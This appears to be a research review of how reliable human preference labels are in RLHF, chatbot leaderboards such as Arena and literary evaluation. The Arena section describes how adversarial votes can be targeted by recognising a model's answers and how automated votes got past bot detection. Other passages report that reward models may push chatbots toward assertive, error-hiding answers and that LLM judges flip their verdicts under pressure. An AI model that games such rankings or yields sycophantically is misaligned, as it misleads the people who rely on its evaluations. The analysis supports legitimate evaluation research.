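Some researchers have gone back to annotators they can supervise. In-person sessions run by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provide some support for this, since nobody failed the typing test and only 2.4% failed any of the five tests. But the team used these sessions to measure false alarms, not to find out whether supervision improves judgements, and participants answered a survey instead of comparing long texts. Supervision makes it much harder to use an agent unnoticed, but annotators can still skim the text.

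Gordon told Retraction Watch that abandoning online data for in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive" because in-person participants are usually less diverse. Less diversity is a serious drawback in a study of what the public prefers. It matters less when a researcher needs a few people to check summaries against their sources, where the main requirement is that they read both.

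## Preference labels for training chatbots: do annotators' choices hold steady?

An annotator who carefully reads two answers and picks one may still pick the other the next day. A company that trains a chatbot on these choices assumes that they reflect people's lasting preferences.

### From a choice to a reward

In RLHF, the reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and often only one person has judged each pair. The model gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

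probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The margin is the difference between the two scores. At a margin of 0, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. This rises to 73% at a margin of 1 and 90% at a margin of 2.2. If the model gave a low probability to the answer the annotator chose, training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's.

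The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). With both methods, random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, as they did in the teachers' average story scores, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer do not.

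### Defending the rejected answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether workers would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference judgements from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain why. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the worker had rejected.

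Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu's workers reported 18 of 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. One worker chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

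The 91% figure is fairly precise despite the small sample. Wu's margin of error, about 4 percentage points either way, treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each worker saw four of them. Allowing for this widens the margin to 5 or 6 points. Whether the result applies to other annotators is less certain. Large AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators, according to Cai and Li (2025) in *Users as Annotators*. These annotators may be more alert or more tired than Prolific workers.

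A worker who failed to report a swap may still have made the first choice for a good reason, rather than at random, and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it was. The page showed no A or B label, and the rejected answer may have looked familiar because the worker had just read it. Some pairs may also have been very similar, since Wu's filter required only about a tenth of the characters to differ.

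Other workers may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Someone who suspects a fault in the website gains nothing by complaining, and may worry that their submission will be refused. Nine workers who had reported no swaps described them in a questionnaire at the end.

The reasons that workers wrote are better evidence about their first choices:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
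| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

When workers did not report a swap but gave reasons that could be traced to one of the answers, 62% of those reasons fitted the original choice. These workers seem to have remembered what they liked, even with the other answer in front of them. The 42 who praised the swapped-in answer are more worrying, but both answers may have had merits. LLMs did the initial sorting, so these shares are less certain than the count of reported swaps.

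In ordinary labelling, the platform records the first click and nobody swaps the answers, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. To find out whether choices are stable, researchers would have to show people the same pairs again after a delay, which Wu lists as future work.

Wu also found that workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.12. Anthropic's researchers had matched their own annotators about 63% of the time, for a kappa of 0.26. But people can disagree with each other even when each person's choices are steady. Wu's workers may, for instance, have consistently weighed helpfulness against possible harm differently from the original annotators.

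### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu then measured how much damage wrong labels would do. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on these pairs: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Both models then predicted the unaltered labels of 8,552 other pairs.

Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the labelled answer higher, fell much more slowly. The results for DeBERTa were as follows.

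| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model's preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Randomly flipping labels can halve the margin between two answers' scores without changing accuracy much, because the flips make a preference look weaker before they reverse it. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a researcher flips 20% of the labels at random, A still wins 74% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The margin that best predicts the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

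A smaller margin is therefore partly the correct response to noisier labels. If all margins shrank equally, every answer would keep its rank, and a developer could multiply the scores to restore the margins. Reversed preferences are a more serious problem. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's preferred answer changed in 11.3% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point because some changes made it agree with the test labels and others made it disagree. Two models trained on the original labels from different random starting points would also disagree about some pairs, so the flips may not explain all of the 11.3%.

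Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on unflipped labels then judged the chosen answers. With half the labels flipped, the selection was no better than picking at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. Yet the flawed model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of two, whatever the scores measure, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

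The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu regards this as a warning because annotators are likely to waver on close calls. But an annotator who guesses on close calls will get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Wu's evidence that close calls are especially vulnerable to swaps also comes from tests of LLM judges, not the 50 workers.

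Nobody knows how many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Wu infers a rate of 10–15% from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators, but that rate looks too low. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong 37% of the time. Wu's flips came on top of these errors, so 16% and 33% are not limits on the total share of wrong labels that a reward model can tolerate. Companies typically use reward models with 7 billion parameters or more. The larger of Wu's two models tolerated more flips, but two models are too few to establish that larger models tolerate more.

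### The same annotator, two ratings

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for it differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

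Both figures include differences that a careful annotator might produce. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the annotator may have liked one answer more than the other.

The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of the seven differed in harmfulness. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records pupils' grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about them. Their average scores were 28 and 51 respectively, and counting that gap as inconsistency penalises annotators for noticing the difference between the prompts.

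The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent provide a fairer test. On these, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of values that would justify both scores. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because annotators as a group also found the first reactor prompt more alarming, giving it an average score of 80, compared with 65 for the second.

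### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator's score can mean four different things, and that each requires a different remedy. They illustrate this with 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real opinion but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
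| Constructed preference: the annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the score reflects a problem with the task or a failure to read | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
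| Genuine preference: the annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information that a model can learn from. Someone who calls the answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another is responding to real features of the text. If that person would prefer it to a rival answer in 75% of contexts, the researchers accept that training on this weak preference can be reasonable.

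The researchers chose only cases with large differences, so the counts don't show how common each type is. Someone who gave an answer 80 points both times could not be among the 44.

The sorting also depends on what the researchers found plausible. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no real preference about such content. The conclusion that people have no real opinions about greetings therefore largely follows from the researchers' own assumption. An annotator who misplaced a slider, or who scored the greeting in light of the rest of the conversation, could have produced the same numbers.

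Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies in annotators' choices are not simply due to carelessness, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This is weak evidence, since careless annotators can pass too.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. These results use a different definition of inconsistency. Three LLMs sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

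inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores for one theme were about as spread out as random scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who reads them carefully might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but one who gives all five a 90 without reading them would count as more consistent, because those scores have no variance within the theme.

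This may also explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who rates every request on a worrying theme as very harmful tends to have a low ratio and a high average. The researchers instead conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive.

Removing annotators also has a smaller effect than the summary suggests. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

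To produce majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Seventeen prompts changed label when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Panels drawn from a random half would also change some labels, especially for prompts near the 50-point line. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 17 changes were due to inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

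### Confident answers hide errors

Annotators can also be consistent and wrong. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Prolific workers, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Although the models are now old, the result is about the annotators who judged the answers.

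| Style of answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers in ordinary answers and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages have a margin of error of around 10 points, and it is unclear whether assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. But the gap between the researchers and the workers on assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have influenced their judgements.

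Inattention in the usual sense doesn't explain it. In a related task, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different prompt, and workers rated it below the proper answer over 97% of the time. Checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is off topic, because it requires a search. Workers were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the pay rates, the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, looking for seven kinds of error in each.

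People also tended to give assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Training a chatbot with a reward model based on such scores could make it sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found possible evidence of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

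An annotator who always trusts the more confident answer will make the same choice when shown the same pair again. Under the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, this would look like a genuine preference. It may be one, but a company that wants accurate answers shouldn't train on it without checking the answers' facts.

Using LLM judges instead of people wouldn't guarantee steadier choices. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, and nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often.

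### Clearer tasks

Some unstable labels come from badly designed tasks. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend short sessions, practice questions and a pilot in which researchers look at why people disagreed. They also warn against trying to define everything. In one project they describe, researchers classified television violence by rules so strict that raters agreed very well, but the home-video comedy *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

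Kraus and Kroll followed their own advice in a study with 80 Prolific workers, after excluding six who failed a control question. The workers saw an example, practised once and then read ten questions that people had asked chatbots. For each, they judged whether answering it would require a personal opinion or a value judgement. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), even though the task was short and carefully prepared.

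The researchers treated the remaining disagreement as legitimate and averaged about 16 responses per question. Most averages leaned towards "yes", so they chose the stricter of two filters for a workplace chatbot. The averages are a reasonable summary of what these workers thought, but they don't quite support the decision, because people can believe that a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it.

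### Weighting annotators by reliability

If several people have judged each pair, a developer can give more weight to the more reliable ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from the labels alone. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the true preference for each pair, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
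2. Re-estimate each annotator's reliability from how often they matched those preferences.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. The method then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives contested pairs less weight in training. With five equally reliable annotators and the scaling coefficient set to 1, a pair with a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous pair gets 0.88, whereas standard DPO would weight them equally.

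Most gains were modest. When Huang and colleagues added the weighting to DPO on a version of Llama 3, the model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On a version of Qwen2.5, a stronger model, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some gains were much larger with SimPO, another training method, which had performed very badly on one of the datasets without the weighting. LLMs judge these benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

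The method also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other, which fits the idea that many forced choices are close calls. But the second dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list to stand in for a person. The reliability of "annotator 3" may therefore be an average over several people.

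A deeper problem is the assumption that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device that is not meant to impose a single correct answer. Even so, an annotator with steady but unusual values will often contradict the estimated preference and so look unreliable. If most annotators trust confident answers, the method will also give less weight to the few who check the facts.

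Cai and Li propose a way to judge the reliability of ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click the better one. The company would take one answer from a strong model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the strong model more often:

chance of choosing the strong model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (strong model's win rate − 0.5)

If the strong model wins 74% of the time among attentive people, a user with an attentiveness of 1 should choose it 74% of the time, and someone who clicks at random should choose it 50% of the time. The company can't work out both attentiveness and the win rate from clicks alone. Users who choose the strong model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference in quality or mostly inattentive to a large one, so the company needs a separate estimate of the win rate.

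In Cai and Li's experiments, keeping only the feedback from the most attentive 80% of users improved the trained chatbot, but the users were simulated, and the attentive ones all had the same taste. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, so the company training the chatbot would discard feedback it couldn't have predicted.

### Disagreement about values

Whether to correct or preserve disagreement among annotators depends on the question they are asked. Kraus and Kroll distinguish between counting the words in a document, where differing answers mean someone made a mistake, and deciding whether a remark is sexist, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs. For the second kind of question, they recommend recruiting people who represent the chatbot's users and keeping the full distribution of answers, since a majority label would hide the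 disagreement.

Subjective questions still get careless answers, and repeating some of the questions helps to separate these from sincere disagreement. Suppose half of a group always prefers answer A and the other half always prefers B. Two people chosen at random will agree about half the time, just as they would if everyone tossed a coin. But when the researcher asks again, everyone with a fixed preference gives the same answer as before, while only about half of the coin-tossers do.

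Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a useful estimate, so the method is better suited to people who rate hundreds of answers than to those who rate only 20, like Wu's workers.

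Repeat labelling can't reveal every reason annotators disagree. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Their labels would look like a stable difference in values, although the two might agree completely once the researcher explained the intended meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the question.

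## Chatbot leaderboards: how careless votes change win rates and rankings

Wrong labels can weaken a reward model, and they can also change which chatbot looks best. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of unpaid visitors to its free website. Unlike crowd workers, these volunteers don't earn more by rushing, but they also face no penalty for choosing an answer they haven't read.

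### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one (*How It Works*). The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking (*FAQ*).

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers also use this formula to train reward models, which score each answer, but Arena uses it to give each model a single score. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, A's score is 0.41 higher. If B also beats model C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, so the leaderboard can rank models that have rarely been compared directly. Chess players use the same formula on the Elo scale, where a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, and ten wins for every loss correspond to a 400-point lead.

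Every score has a confidence interval. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes a method that ranks one model below another only if the first model's whole interval lies below the second's. Models with overlapping intervals can therefore share a rank.

### What random votes do

Suppose that a share q of voters click at random, and that the other voters choose the better model with probability p. The random voters choose it half the time, so:

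observed win rate = (1 − q) × p + q × 0.5 = 0.5 + (1 − q)(p − 0.5)

If 30% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 57%. The better model's lead over 50% shrinks by 30%, from 10 points to 7. Random votes will not put the weaker model ahead in the long run, however many there are.

The leaderboard does need more votes to detect the smaller lead. For an observed win rate w, the number is approximately:

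votes needed = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the lead (80% power). Detecting a lead takes about 194 votes at a win rate of 60% and about 398 at 57%. Making 30% of the votes random lowers a 60% win rate to 57%, so it roughly doubles the number of votes needed.

Random votes are worse than missing ones. If the operators could recognise and delete them, 277 votes would be enough, because 70% of those, or 194, would remain. If the random votes stay in, the operators need another 121 votes.

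Small leaderboards can tolerate few careless votes. *BrowserArena* (2025) ranks AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, using 109 comparisons. Even if none of the votes were careless, that would be too few to reliably detect a 60% win rate for a single pair of agents. When new annotators judged the same comparisons, their majority choice matched the original vote on 63.2% of questions.

Random votes can also reorder models if they make up a larger share of the votes on some models than on others. Suppose that careful voters choose model A over its rivals 60% of the time and model B 58% of the time. If 30% of the votes on A are random but only 10% of those on B, A's measured win rate is 57.0% and B's is 57.2%, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would make this wrong order look more certain.

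Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are random, but the share does not appear to have grown in 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. A growing share of random votes would have pulled the stronger model's win rate towards 50%. In 2024 that win rate showed no trend, even though the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards rose while their choices between models held steady. Their test would not detect a constant share of random votes.

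### When voters share a shortcut

Random errors cancel out because they favour neither model. But suppose 30% of voters skip the reading and choose the longer answer, and the weaker model always writes more. The better model then gets 60% of the remaining 70% of votes, or 42% of the total, and loses. A million votes would make the confidence interval very narrow, but the ranking would still be wrong. The two models would tie if about 17% of voters took this shortcut.

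An early experiment shows how strong such a preference can be. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct and others contained deliberate mistakes, and each was about 50 or 100 words long. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

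The researchers paid 377 Mechanical Turk workers to compare the answers in pairs. Each had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The researchers then calculated an Elo score for each version.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
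| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers scored long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to choosing the answer with errors about 58% of the time. The experts' scores imply that they would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time.

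The workers may have seen the errors but cared more about detail, which the instructions told them to consider. In a second version of the task, the researchers therefore asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the workers gave short answers with several major errors 955 points and short correct ones 963, so the two were almost equally likely to be preferred. The experts, who caught most of the errors but not all, gave them 787 and 1040.

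The experts made only about 33 comparisons per version, so any one of their scores could be off by about 100 points. That error is too small to explain the gaps between correct answers and those with major errors. A better objection is that the crowd workers may not have read the answers. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, but reading two 100-word answers in that time means reading 600 words a minute. The study therefore can't distinguish workers who read and believed the errors from those who chose by length without reading.

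Companies can also train a model to suit voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The operators added the publicly released version separately. More votes on the customised model would have measured its appeal more precisely, but would not have shown whether its answers were more accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a separate objection, that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish the best score. Arena replied that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several.

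### Simulating bad votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) describes three sources of poor votes. Apathetic voters click at random because they have no reason to take care. Adversarial voters want a particular model to win. Arbitrary votes come from people who try to choose well but can't find a meaningful difference between the answers.

To measure the effect of the first two, the researchers took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and assumed they were all right. They replaced some of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking, and recorded the positions of three arbitrarily chosen models. In a second simulation, the replacement votes all favoured the model whose position was being recorded.

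| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% adversarial votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved two of the three models by five places. In their summary, the researchers give five places as the maximum change for both random and adversarial votes, but adversarial votes moved Llama-2-13b-chat up 11 places.

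The models' scores were probably very close together, so a small change in win rate could move a model five places. The models had about 1,800 votes each on average, and replacing a tenth of them at random would typically move a model's win rate by only about half a percentage point. The direction of the changes also looks like chance, since Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%. Zhao and colleagues sorted the models by score alone, whereas Arena would show many models with such close scores as tied. The simulation is good evidence against reading much into small differences in rank, but weaker evidence that apathetic voters could lift a poor model to the top.

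The top-ranked models can be just as close. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes could change which model came first. This is a worst case because they searched for the most influential votes, and careless votes would be very unlikely to be the same ones. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses carefully written questions and expert judges, were notably more robust. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also found a set of 3,355 expert judgements more robust than crowdsourced votes. The expert judging may be the reason, but any ranking is harder to change when the models are further apart in quality.

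Adversarial votes are a more serious threat because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. The voter has to recognise the target model's answers, which a developer can do by checking whether its own model would have been likely to choose each word. This method recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and rejected 87% to 90% of the others. In October 2024, the researchers also got automated votes past the live site's bot detection. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

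To study arbitrary votes, the researchers asked four computer-science undergraduates to compare answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time. Even so, their agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.27 depending on which models and which quality the students were judging. Removing voters who disagree with the majority would therefore remove careful people as well as apathetic ones.

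Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes aren't noise. If people can't choose between two models' answers to a common kind of question, the models are about equally good at it, and a win rate near 50% correctly reflects that. People may also disagree because they want different things from a text, which isn't an error either. But a single vote looks the same whether the voter found the answers equally good or never read them.

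### How Arena screens votes now

A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A win rate based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters. Since July 2025, the site has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter discards conversations in which someone tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name, and these make up less than 4% of the total.

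In September 2025, Arena introduced a filter for careless voting. It removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, whose choices seem arbitrary instead of based on the answers. The changelog doesn't explain the test. Chiang and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags users who depart too far from them. This works best on people who vote often, but at the time Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The test also can't distinguish random voting from careful voting when two models are evenly matched, because both produce the same pattern.

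Arena handles some shared biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a term for length, the formula becomes:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + b × difference in length))

The coefficient b is estimated from the votes. If voters favour longer answers whichever model wrote them, b captures that preference and removes it from the scores. Arena calls this adjustment style control. It can overcorrect, because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes the answer better.

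In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases. It had begun to insert comparisons into ordinary chats, and in these comparisons voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Showing each model on the left equally often cancels out the first bias but not the second.

These corrections work for features that software can measure, such as length, position and company. Factual errors that voters overlook are harder to correct for, because someone has to find them first.

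### The case for volunteers

Arena defends open voting by arguing that evaluation should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". Its visitors ask about whatever they need, in over 100 languages, and no small panel could write such a varied set of questions. Developers also can't prepare for new questions as they can for a fixed test. By October 2024, the site had collected over two million votes, more than enough to outweigh a moderate share of random ones unless the models are nearly tied.

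People who ask their own questions also have a reason to read the answers, unlike the workers in *Style Over Substance*. They know best whether an answer met their need, but they may judge its accuracy poorly, since people often ask because they don't know.

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having experts judge some of the same comparisons. Voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.08 between crowd workers and experts in Wu and Aji's experiment, because percent agreement includes matches due to chance. Such matches are common here because the comparisons pitted GPT-4-Turbo against much weaker models. If voters and experts each chose the stronger model 80% of the time without reading, they would still agree on 68% of comparisons.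 With that much chance agreement, 72% to 83% would be a kappa of 0.13 to 0.47.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. If the overlooked errors are spread evenly across models, they mainly shrink the differences between scores. But if some models make more errors that sound convincing, those models will rank too high, and adding more voters of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

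## Literary prose: trained writers and general readers prefer different texts

When crowd workers and experts prefer different pieces of fiction, researchers can't assume that the experts are right, because preferring one piece to another isn't a mistake in the way that overlooking a factual error in a chatbot's answer is.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of trained writers and general readers. Both groups read the same pairs of literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by AI, without knowing which was which.

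### Imitating fifty authors

Every excerpt imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Ernest Hemingway. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage, then wrote up to 450 words based on the summary. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts.

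GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author from the same prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. The training data excluded the passage that everyone had to imitate. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how well current AI writes, but they still show how the readers differ.

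This gave 150 pairs with prompted AI and 90 with fine-tuned AI. Readers chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer in style to the author's original passage, which they were shown for that question. Three of the 28 writers and 19 general readers (21 for the fine-tuned pairs) answered each question about each pair. Writers never judged their own work. The 516 general readers were Prolific workers from the US and UK with a college degree and a perfect approval record. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

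### Odds ratios and shares

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 57.8% of the time, its odds are 0.578 / 0.422, or 1.37, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.422 / 0.578, or 0.73. The odds ratio is the AI excerpt's odds divided by the human excerpt's, about 1.9. Readers preferred the AI writing if the ratio is above 1 and the human writing if it is below 1.

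This ratio exaggerates the preference if read as "times as often", so the shares are easier to interpret. Choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, so the human excerpt's odds are the reciprocal of the AI's odds, and dividing one by the other squares the AI's odds. The trained readers chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the prompted AI excerpt, which the researchers describe as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing.

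| AI text | Question | Readers | Chose AI | Odds ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Trained | 27% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 57% | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Trained | 29% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 51% | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Trained | 58% | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 70% | 5.42 | 0.12 |
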